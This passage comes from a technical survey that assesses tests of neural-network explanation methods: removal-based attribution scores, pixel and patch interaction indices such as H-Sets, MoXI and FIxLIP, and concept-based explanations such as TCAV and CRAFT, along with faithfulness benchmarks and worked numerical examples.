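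Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its CPD score by alternating positive and negative points. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so removing many positive points in a row soon stops having an effect, while alternating keeps the prediction moving. Because CPD counts every change in the prediction, it also adds up the network's reactions to unusual inputs. TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients depends on the replacement value. With a tenth of the points replaced by zero, which is where both methods' paths start, TIMING scored 0.597 and Integrated Gradients 0.549. With averages as the replacement, they scored 0.250 and 0.243, and Gradient SHAP tied with TIMING.

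A high CPD doesn't guarantee a good match with planted signals either. On one artificial dataset, TIMING had the highest CPD, at 0.208, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.43. ContraLSP had a lower CPD, at 0.158, but a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.85. Part of the gap in recall may come from the answer key, as in the tests of Dynamask.

### Redundant inputs and joint effects

Two models again take five inputs, of which only A and B matter. In the first model, either A or B is enough for an output of 1, while the second needs both. One attribution map ranks A and B as the top two inputs, and another ranks A first and B last.

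| Model | Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | A and B first | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Either is enough | A first, B last | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both are necessary | A and B first | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Both are necessary | A first, B last | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Insertion misses the error when either input is enough, as in the photograph of two dogs, and deletion misses it when both are necessary, because removing A alone takes the output to zero. Testing one input at a time doesn't solve the problem, because it gives both A and B a score of zero when either is enough, as occlusion does. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their patch test has this limitation.

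With more redundancy, no ranking can satisfy every removal test. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) put ten such tests into a common notation and argue that a single ideal map would be optimal on all of them. They assume that a map exists whose summed scores rank any collection of removed sets by how much their removal lowers the output. Consider a model whose output gains 1 if A or B is present and another 1 if C or D is present. Removing A and B lowers the output by 1, while removing A and C leaves it unchanged, so B must score higher than C. But removing C and D also lowers the output by 1, while removing B and D leaves it unchanged, so C must score higher than B. Both can't be true, so no such map exists for this model. Guo and colleagues also train a network to produce maps that do well on these tests, so a good score is weaker evidence for those maps than for a method developed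 independently of the tests.

An evenly distributed signal causes the opposite difficulty. If a network responds to the average brightness of a picture and every pixel is equally bright, deleting the pixels in any order produces the same straight line, so every map, including a random one, gets an area of 0.5.

A good removal score is therefore most informative when a few separate inputs carry the evidence. If a map beats random maps of similar shape under several replacement values, its top-ranked inputs probably affect the network's output more than the rest. The score depends only on the order of the attributions, so changing those in the first example from 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would not change either curve.

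## Tests of interaction explanations

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Interaction explanations build on a quantity that compares four versions of the input, in which both, one or neither of two inputs are present while everything else stays the same:

$$\Delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither}) .$$

This pair score is the joint effect of the two inputs minus their separate effects. For the product of two inputs at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For their average it is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where either input is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The pair score therefore distinguishes three models that get the same map from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

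When there are other inputs, the pair score depends on which of them are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every possible context $S$, where $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the pair score with exactly the inputs in $S$ present besides $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,d\}\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S) .$$

The Harsanyi dividend extends the idea to groups of any size. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the dividend of a group $T$ is

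$$d(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S) .$$

The alternating signs subtract the contributions of all smaller groups inside $T$. For a pair, the dividend is the pair score with all other inputs absent. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), every pair has a dividend of 0 and the group of three has a dividend of 1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2, because two of the inputs have a joint effect only when the third is present.

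Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, derived from Integrated Gradients, needs no removed inputs. An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply the method a second time and ask how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

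The scores are complete when summed over all ordered pairs, including each input paired with itself. For the product of two inputs, the second derivative is 1 and the integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = 1/4$. For the average, both are 0. The method therefore separates the two models, but it oddly assigns each input of the product a "main effect" of 1/4, although neither has any effect alone.

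Networks built from rectifiers are linear almost everywhere, so their second derivatives are zero there. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each rectifier with a smooth curve close to it, without retraining. They tested the method on simulated data with ten independent inputs and a target made of 20 pairwise interactions. When they removed the interactions the method scored highest and retrained, the error grew faster than with three of the four other methods. On the interaction type they plotted, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did better but needed much more computation. This is good evidence that the method can find interactions in small tables, but finding them in images is much harder.

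### The cost on images

An image cut into 14 by 14 patches has 196 patches, 19,110 pairs of patches and 1,235,780 triples. The 50,176 pixels of a VGG-16 input form about 1.26 billion pairs. The exact Shapley interaction index for a single pair of patches averages over all $2^{194}$ subsets of the other patches. Janizek and colleagues estimated that, even with sampling, computing the index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each.

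Researchers get round this by grouping pixels into segments, searching for a few important combinations, sampling the contexts or using second derivatives. Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, works on segments, often called superpixels. It computes the pair score in only two contexts, one with all other segments present and one with all of them absent, then squares and averages the results. Pairs that overlap merge into larger sets. The score of a set $I$ is the output with only that set present, minus the output at the baseline:

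$$\phi(I) = f(x_I) - f(x') .$$

This formula does not subtract the inputs' separate effects, so it gives the pair a score of 1 for both the product and the average. Archipelago distinguishes the two models only through detection, which groups the product's inputs into one set but keeps the average's inputs separate, with a score of 1/2 each. Detection squares the interaction effect and so discards its sign. As a result, the product and the model in which either input is enough both end up with one set and a score of 1.

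Archipelago found the interacting pairs perfectly in four artificial functions of 40 inputs. Five rival methods did no better than chance on three of them or did not apply, but Tsang and colleagues had designed those functions to suit the two contexts that Archipelago checks. On photographs, they tested plausibility rather than faithfulness, by measuring whether high scores fell on segments that people had labelled with the predicted class. Archipelago scored 0.92, Integrated Gradients 0.79 and the Shapley interaction index 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

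Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) propose a search called MoXI in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*. MoXI starts with the patch that gives the highest confidence alone, then repeatedly adds whichever patch raises the confidence most. The gain from each new patch equals its effect alone plus its pair score with the whole set chosen so far. A patch that repeats information already in the set therefore has a low gain, even if it is valuable alone. Ordering all 196 patches takes at most 19,306 runs of the network.

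With only 4% of each image visible, a small vision transformer classified 90% of the test images correctly from the patches MoXI chose, 25% from the patches with the highest Shapley values, and 2% from those chosen by Grad-CAM. This test is an insertion curve, which measures accuracy as patches are added, and MoXI chooses patches to maximise the model's confidence during insertion. The result therefore shows that MoXI's search works, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on those patches when it sees the whole image.

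The search can also miss a combination of inputs that have no effect individually. If a model computes $x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, MoXI picks $x_3$ first and then has no basis for choosing between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its top two inputs are therefore never the best pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### H-Sets

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for interactions between individual pixels. Their method has five steps:

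1. A separate segmentation network divides the photograph into regions. In each region, the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score becomes a starting point.
2. The method computes the second derivatives of the class score for the starting pixel paired with every other pixel. Pixels whose value exceeds a threshold of 0.5 join its set.
3. It repeats the search from the pixels that have just joined, until the set holds 2,000 inputs for ImageNet or 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
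4. After collecting five sets, it gives each one a score.
5. It combines the scores into a single attribution map.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe the regions as a guide that keeps merges mostly within one region, but their printed algorithm uses the regions only to choose the starting points. The threshold admits only positive second derivatives. Two pixels that can replace each other have a negative second derivative, so the method never joins them directly.

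The paper presents the set score as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend. For a subset $T$ of the set, let $\hat a_T$ be the direction of length 1 that moves only the pixels in $T$ from the baseline towards the image. The method averages the size of the slope in that direction along the usual straight line, and then adds up the results for randomly sampled subsets:

$$a(I) \approx \sum_{T \subseteq I} \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot \hat a_T\big|\,d\alpha .$$

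This score is not the dividend, because every term is positive and it never subtracts the separate effects. For the two-input product, the gradient at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so each single input contributes 1/2 and the pair contributes $1/\sqrt2$, for a total of 1.71. For the two-input average, the gradient is $(1/2, 1/2)$ everywhere, which gives the same three terms and the same total. The true dividends are 1 for the product and 0 for the average. The score also exceeds the total change in output, which is 1, so it violates the completeness bound that the paper claims for it.

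Restoring the alternating signs would not fix the score, because both models would then get 0.71 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.29. As long as the slope keeps the same sign along the line, each term depends only on the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores in $T$, and those scores are the same for both models. Computing a true dividend requires the network's output with parts of the image missing.

H-Sets therefore uses interactions only to choose which pixels belong together, and its last step, which combines the sets into one map, discards most of that information. A viewer of the map can't tell which pixels belong to which set, or whether the network needs a set as a whole. Mehrotra and colleagues' test can't detect the grouping either, because it removes pixels in order of their scores.

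That test is ROAD, which removes pixels and fills each one in from its neighbours. The table gives the area over the removal curve for 1,000 correctly classified images, averaged here over four networks. Higher values are better.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| H-Sets with random starting pixels | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| MoXI | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Archipelago | 0.26 | 0.33 |
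| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.46 |

H-Sets beat Integrated Gradients, Archipelago and MoXI on every network and both datasets. But DeepLIFT, an ordinary attribution method, beat H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks and had a slightly higher average across all four.

Much of H-Sets' advantage seems to come from the starting pixels, which Integrated Gradients supplies. With random starting pixels, H-Sets scored below plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four networks for CUB. The interactions seem to matter less. On the one ImageNet network where Mehrotra and colleagues varied the threshold, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. ROAD also rewards compact shapes, so a useful control would have been to grow sets of the same size around the same pixels by distance alone.

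A second measure correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero, including most of those for H-Sets, whose best was 0.25 on one network. The paper also reports a planted-signal test on handwritten digits, in which H-Sets marked a small added patch that revealed the class. This suggests that the segmentation step didn't steer the map towards the digit, as it could have. However, the test doesn't check whether H-Sets finds interactions, which is its purpose, because a patch in one place is not an interaction.

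### Models that match images with text

CLIP, a widely used image–text model, turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and returns the cosine similarity between them. Its prediction is itself a match between parts. As a simplified case, suppose that the picture's list is the sum of one list $p_i$ per patch, and the caption's is the sum of one list $w_j$ per word. Before scaling, the similarity is then

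$$\Big(\sum_i p_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} p_i \cdot w_j ,$$

which consists entirely of pairs. An attribution map with one score per patch and one per word cannot show which word matched which patch.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) approximates the similarity between an image and its caption using a constant, one score per patch or word, and one score per pair of them. Its method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and caption and picks the scores that best predict the resulting similarities. Each part stays visible with probability $p$. With $p = 0.5$, every combination of visible parts counts equally, which gives the Banzhaf interaction index. A higher $p$ gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, which are closer to what the model normally receives.

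The fitted scores also show how an ordinary map loses information. The single score of part $i$ in such a map is

$$e_i + p\sum_{j \ne i} e_{ij} ,$$

where $e_i$ is its separate effect and $e_{ij}$ its pair scores. With $p = 0.5$, each input of the product gets 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and each input of the average gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

FIxLIP is computationally practical because CLIP processes pictures and captions separately. A thousand masked pictures and a thousand masked captions need only 2,000 runs, and pairing every picture with every caption then gives a million similarities. Baniecki and colleagues used budgets of about two million similarities.

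The main test used a grid of four photographs and a caption naming one to four of the objects. A correct explanation links each word positively to its own photograph and negatively to the others. The table gives the correct share of the total score, averaged over 500 grids. Random scores would reach 0.25. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient-based attribution method for CLIP. XCLIP, from *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), uses the approach of Integrated Hessians to score only pairs of one patch and one word.

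| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The ordinary maps fail with several objects because they cannot represent the answer. Baniecki and colleagues rightly call this a sanity check. The gap is much smaller in the column for one object, which is a fairer comparison because a user could make a separate map for each word.

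XCLIP did best with several objects but failed at ranking parts for insertion and deletion on 1,000 captioned photographs. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the failure to XCLIP leaving out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the picture or within the caption. FIxLIP did well on both tests. Baniecki and colleagues also report that ordinary maps and XCLIP predict the similarity of randomly masked inputs with a rank correlation of only about 0.5. FIxLIP does better, but part of its lead comes from fitting its scores to this kind of input.

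In one of their examples, a picture whose caption included the word "doll", the strongest pair linked that word to a patch of the image containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary map could have marked both the word and the patch without showing that the model had mistakenly matched them.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, estimate an interaction for every pair of patch and word by sampling contexts. A picture with 49 patches takes 70 seconds on a laptop. They call the result a Shapley interaction index, but their printed algorithm draws every subset with equal probability, which estimates the Banzhaf index. (The text also mentions stratifying the samples by size.)

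Wang and Wang's evidence consists largely of examples. In one, a visual question-answering model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?", and most of the interaction was negative. They interpret this as useful suppression of the white dog. In others, they interpret negative interactions as the cause of an error, and positive ones as helpful or harmful depending on whether the answer was right. Because they can interpret every combination of sign and correctness, these examples are at most weak evidence for the scores.

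In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) add a redundancy score because a pair score near zero or below can mean several things. The redundancy score is high if one part alone achieves almost as much as both together. In the two-input examples, it is 1 if either input is enough, 0.33 for the average and 0 for the product. They tested both scores on networks that classify film posters with plot summaries, app screens, and tweets with images. Hiding the highest-scoring pairs hurt performance more than hiding random pairs. But hiding a pair also removes the separate effects of its two members, so the drop doesn't confirm that they interact. Comparing pairs whose members have similar separate effects would be more informative.

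### Time series

Pair scores should be useful for time series. If each whole peak is treated as one input, the alarm that needs peaks at both step 10 and step 14 has a pair score of 1, and the alarm that needs only one peak, at either step, has a pair score of −1. But there is little evidence from trained time-series models, and the available methods mostly score something other than a pair's joint effect.

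*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) argues that scoring each variable at each time step separately spreads a joint pattern over many scores, so it computes Shapley values for groups of variables over stretches of time. This may make the result easier to read, but a group score does not show whether the members of the group interact. A group containing both inputs gets a score of 1 for both the product and the average.

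Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, link one variable at one time to another variable later. They build the explanation into a new model for hospital records, which uses attention, a set of learned weights that control how much each time step draws on the others. The influence of variable $i$ at time $t$ on variable $j$ at a later time $t'$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(t,i;\,t',j) = C_{t,i}\; A_{t,t'}\; C_{t',j} ,$$

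where $C$ scores each cell separately and $A$ is the average attention between the two times.

The attention term depends on the times but not on the variables, which is a serious limitation. Suppose heart rate affects later blood pressure and oxygen affects later breathing rate, with no other links. If all four cells have a score of 1 and the attention is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 to both real links and to two false ones, from heart rate to breathing rate and from oxygen to blood pressure. Two cells that contribute to the prediction additively, without interacting, can also get a high score.

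Li and Padman tested the model on 1,422 patients with kidney disease and 65,366 intensive care stays. For the kidney patients, hiding the visit with the most attention changed the model's output (before conversion to a probability) by 0.42, compared with 0.08 for the visit with the least. Hiding the highest-ranked variable changed it by 0.51, compared with 0.11 for one of the lowest-ranked. These results support the scores for single visits and single variables but do not test the links, which Li and Padman illustrate with diagrams of individual patients.

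None of these studies ran a direct test of interaction explanations. Such a test would build a dependence between two variables at different times into the data, check that the trained network uses it, and compare the pair scores with those of a network that uses the same cells additively.

### Baselines, rival indices and size

Pair scores depend on the choice of baseline, as ordinary attribution scores do. For example, a network could check whether two shapes match in brightness by multiplying their values, with bright coded as 1 and dark as −1, so that an output of 1 means a match. For a picture with two bright shapes and a grey baseline of 0, the pair score is 1 and each shape alone has no effect. With a dark baseline of −1, the pair score is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each shape alone has an effect of −2. If both shapes are dark, the dark baseline gives zero for everything, although the network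 makes the same comparison. Vision transformers can process a picture with patches left out, so no fill colour is needed. MoXI uses this approach, but a picture with most of its patches missing is still off-distribution.

The indices also disagree with each other. For the product of three inputs, each pair scores 0 as a Harsanyi dividend, 0.5 as a Shapley interaction index and 1/9 in each direction under Integrated Hessians. Under FIxLIP, the score equals $p$, which the user can set to 0.3 or 0.7. The Shapley interaction index also has several versions. Wang and Wang's formula gives half the value used here, and Kim and colleagues' formula divides that half by the number of inputs.

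Lists of desirable properties have not settled which interaction method to use. A table in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists the Shapley interaction index as having only one of six such properties and as lacking linearity. But the index is a weighted sum of model outputs, so the score for a sum of two models is always the sum of their scores.

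The results are also too large to read in full. A picture of 196 patches with a caption of 30 word pieces has 25,425 pairs. In Li and Padman's data, a kidney patient's record with 38 variables at each of eight visits has 40,432 possible links between variables at different visits. Li and Padman display only the three strongest influences at each step, and Archipelago shows only a few sets. Baniecki and colleagues let the user select one word and see its pair scores as an ordinary map of the picture. This works well for captions because a word is a natural thing to ask about, while a single patch or time step rarely is.

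A pair score also does not show which relation between the two inputs the model uses. If two peaks in a heartbeat get a high score together, the classifier's output may depend on the delay between them or on how their heights compare.

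## Tests of concept explanations on images

Concept explanations score properties such as stripes or wheels, so they can show what in an image a network responds to, which attribution maps leave out. Unlike pixels, which are given in the input, concepts have to be found inside the network. An explanation that cites stripes is therefore correct only if the part of the network labelled "stripes" responds to stripes and the network uses that part for its prediction.

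### How the methods find and score concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", in 2018. The user supplies some images that show a concept, such as striped textures, and some that don't. Let $g$ be the network up to a chosen layer and $h_k$ the rest, which turns that layer's activations into the score for class $k$. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets of images, and the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the derivative along that direction:

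$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k\big(g(x)\big)\cdot v .$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_k(x)$ is positive.

Suppose the layer has two units, with $h_k = 3a_1 - a_2$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $S_k = 1.8 - 0.8 = 1$ for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 even if no image of the class contains stripes. In earlier layers the derivative varies between images, but it still measures how $h_k$ would change if the activations moved slightly towards "stripes".

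CRAFT needs no labelled examples. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, take the images that a network assigns to one class, cut random crops from them and collect the crops' activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop. They then approximate $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \tfrac12 \big\lVert A - UW^{\top} \big\rVert_F^2 .$$

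Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how strongly one crop shows each concept. For example, if a crop has activations (4, 2, 6), they are twice the concept (2, 1, 0) plus twice the concept (0, 0, 3).

To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each strength by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that remains on average when all the other multipliers are fixed:

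$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

This index includes interactions but doesn't separate them from individual effects. If the output is the average of two concepts, each scores 0.50. If the output is their product, each scores 4/7, or 0.57. Each also scores 4/7 if either concept is enough ($M_1 + M_2 - M_1M_2$). Scores that sum to more than 1 show that concepts interact, but a reader can't tell what kind of interaction it is or, with more than two concepts, which of them interact.

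CRAFT also makes an attribution map for each concept and can split a vague concept into parts by factorising the activations of an earlier layer. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people with shovels. People chose these names by looking at image crops, so the names are interpretations.

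Concept Relevance Propagation, from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), extends LRP. It pauses the backward pass at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one or more selected channels (the outputs of individual filters), sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. The LRP rule is linear in the relevance it propagates, so the maps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that a single channel need not correspond to a single concept that people can understand.

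Sparse autoencoders try to avoid this problem by learning new directions, usually many more than the layer has channels. For activations $x$, they compute

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad x \approx uV ,$$

where the rows of $V$ are the concept directions and training keeps most entries of $u$ at zero. *FaCT* uses 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active at any one position in the image. All classes share the same concepts.

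### Reproducing the output from the concepts

If an explanation lists the concepts in an image and their importance for each class, a reader should be able to work out roughly what the network returned. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turned this idea into a test. They reconstruct the score of class $i$ as a weighted sum,

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P_k(h; V_i) ,$$

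where $h$ is the input to the network's final layer, $P_k(h; V_i)$ is the strength of the $k$th concept for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. The final layer itself has this form. Apart from an additive constant, it multiplies $h$ by a weight vector $f_i$, so the direction of $f_i$ can serve as a concept and its length as the importance.

The test compares the reconstructed class scores with the true ones, and also measures the distance between the two sets of class probabilities, $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reconstruction gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

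Earlier tests were easier to pass. The test for ICE, which also factorises activations, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them to the network's own final layer, without using the importance scores. The test for ConceptSHAP, which learns directions that preserve the network's accuracy, trains a small network of about a million weights to turn the concepts back into activations. Both tests cover only one class per image. Tests of other methods deleted concepts, an approach Kumar and Ahuja reject for the same reasons that make pixel removal unreliable.

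The tests were compared on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation consisted of the final layer's own weights. Its importance scores were then randomised, and finally its concepts as well. The table gives the distance between the class probabilities.

| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
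| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's test did not detect the random importances at all, and ConceptSHAP's test scored the fully random explanation higher than the perfect one. The weighted sum was certain to do well in the first column because it has the same form as the final layer, but its other two results show a real advantage.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals. CDISCO finds directions by singular value decomposition. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD adds an image segmentation model.

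| Method | Distance in probabilities | Average error in class scores | Rank correlation across classes | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
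| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |

CRAFT is no better than the random explanation in the previous table when measured by the distance in probabilities. Yet its weighted sum picks the network's top class for 91% of images, compared with only 1% for the random explanation. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance and were not designed as multipliers for class scores. If the reconstructed scores are too small, the probabilities are almost flat even when the right class ranks first.

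A common scale factor can't explain the low rank correlations. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the failure to methods that look for a class's concepts only in images of that class. The strength of a "chair" concept may mean little in a photograph of a piano, so the reconstruction gets the classes the network didn't choose wrong. This is a serious problem for explaining why the network chose one class over another, but it matters less for showing what supported the chosen class.

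Results on other tasks were also uneven. For a network that detects facial attributes, the reconstruction from MCD matched the network on 97% of attributes, compared with 82% for the sparse autoencoder and 20% for CRAFT. For a vision transformer that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6.

Adding more concepts barely improved the faithfulness of CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, and sometimes reduced it. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although a deletion test in the original HU-MCD paper had favoured HU-MCD overall.

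This test doesn't apply in the same form to pixel attribution. A complete attribution map adds up to the output by construction, but only for the image it explains, and it doesn't predict the output for other images. Concept explanations are meant to be more general, because the same directions and importances apply to many images. The test covers only the final layer, where the network's calculation is simplest, so even a perfect score would not show how the network arrived at the concepts.

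### Where a concept appears

Most concept explanations ignore layout. In an earlier preprint, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, added a weight $s_{i,k,j}$ for how much concept $k$ counts towards class $i$ at position $j$:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_j \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,(h_j \cdot v_{i,k})\, s_{i,k,j}, \qquad \sum_j s_{i,k,j} = 1 .$$

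They removed the step in which a ResNet-50 averages its activations over the image, so that the final layer could treat each of the 49 positions differently. They then kept each method's concept directions fixed and fitted either the importances alone or both the importances and the locations to the network's outputs on training images. The table gives the distance in class probabilities on test images.

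| Source of the concept directions | Original importances | Fitted importances | Fitted importances and locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.870 | 0.631 | 0.426 |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 | 0.203 |
| ICE | 0.977 | 0.308 | 0.121 |
| Principal components | 0.879 | 0.216 | 0.055 |
| Directions fitted to the outputs | – | 0.123 | 0.023 |

The middle column supports a milder reading of the benchmark, because CRAFT's directions contain much more information about the output than its original importances show. Plain principal components, which are not chosen for their meaning, reproduce the output even better, so concepts can reproduce the output well without being recognisable to people.

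Including locations reduced the error for every method, but it also added 49 adjustable numbers per concept, and some of the gain may come from this flexibility. Locations can't help in most modern networks, which average over positions before the final layer.

Even an explanation that fits the network well can fail on unfamiliar images. Kumar and colleagues searched for small changes to 100 training images that would increase the mismatch between the explanation and the network. With fitted importances and locations, the average distance between the two rose from 0.135 to 0.679 for CRAFT's concepts and from 0.009 to 0.388 for the directions fitted to the outputs. Someone reading the concepts in such an image could expect a very different prediction from the network's.

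### The choice of example images

Methods such as TCAV depend on the images that define each concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed TCAV directions for 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal. The directions recognised their concepts well within each collection, but the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08 on average and −0.02 for "rock".

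A direction that detects a concept accurately can still give the wrong importance score. Suppose two units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, respond identically to rocks, but the network's score depends only on $a_1$. The perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect rocks perfectly. The derivative is positive along the first and zero along the second, so TCAV would rate rocks as important or irrelevant depending on which direction the examples happened to produce.

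Other methods were just as sensitive. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple explanation that predicts the classifier's output from the objects in each picture. For hockey arenas, the explanation used "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when fitted with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" when fitted with Pascal. They also used NetDissect to label 123 individual units of the network, and 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Such a unit may respond to both, or to something they have in common.

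In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues question whether networks could be using the concepts at all. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub, these objects should be easier to recognise than the bathroom. They measured how well a linear classifier could learn each concept from a standard network's features, using average precision adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the birds' attributes and 65.9% for the species. The top five concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

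This is good reason to doubt the concepts, but it doesn't rule them out. A network can classify a scene reliably using weak evidence from many hard-to-detect objects. The linear classifier also took a network's final features as input, where a concept used by an earlier layer may no longer be easy to detect.

### Concepts in the wrong place

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts, then classify the image from those concepts alone. In the post-hoc version, an existing network supplies the features, and TCAV-style directions turn them into concept values. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this version on bird photographs in which people had marked the visible attributes and the centre of each body part.

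Their location test traces a concept back to the feature maps. If $E_k$ is the map of channel $k$ and $c_{jk}$ is that channel's weight in the direction of concept $j$, the concept's map is

$$F_j = \frac1d \sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}\, E_k ,$$

where $d$ is the number of channels. The network averages each channel over the image before computing the concept value, so the average of $F_j$ is exactly that value divided by $d$. The map is therefore a correct account of which positions in the last feature maps produced the concept value. Each position can draw on a large part of the photograph, however, so a high value over the wing may still include information from the beak.

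Aysel and colleagues found that even the most important concepts were often absent from the photograph. When a concept was present, its map often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. They trace the problem partly to attributes that naturally occur together. If birds with a certain beak usually have a certain wing colour, a classifier trained to find the beak can succeed by detecting the wing colour instead.

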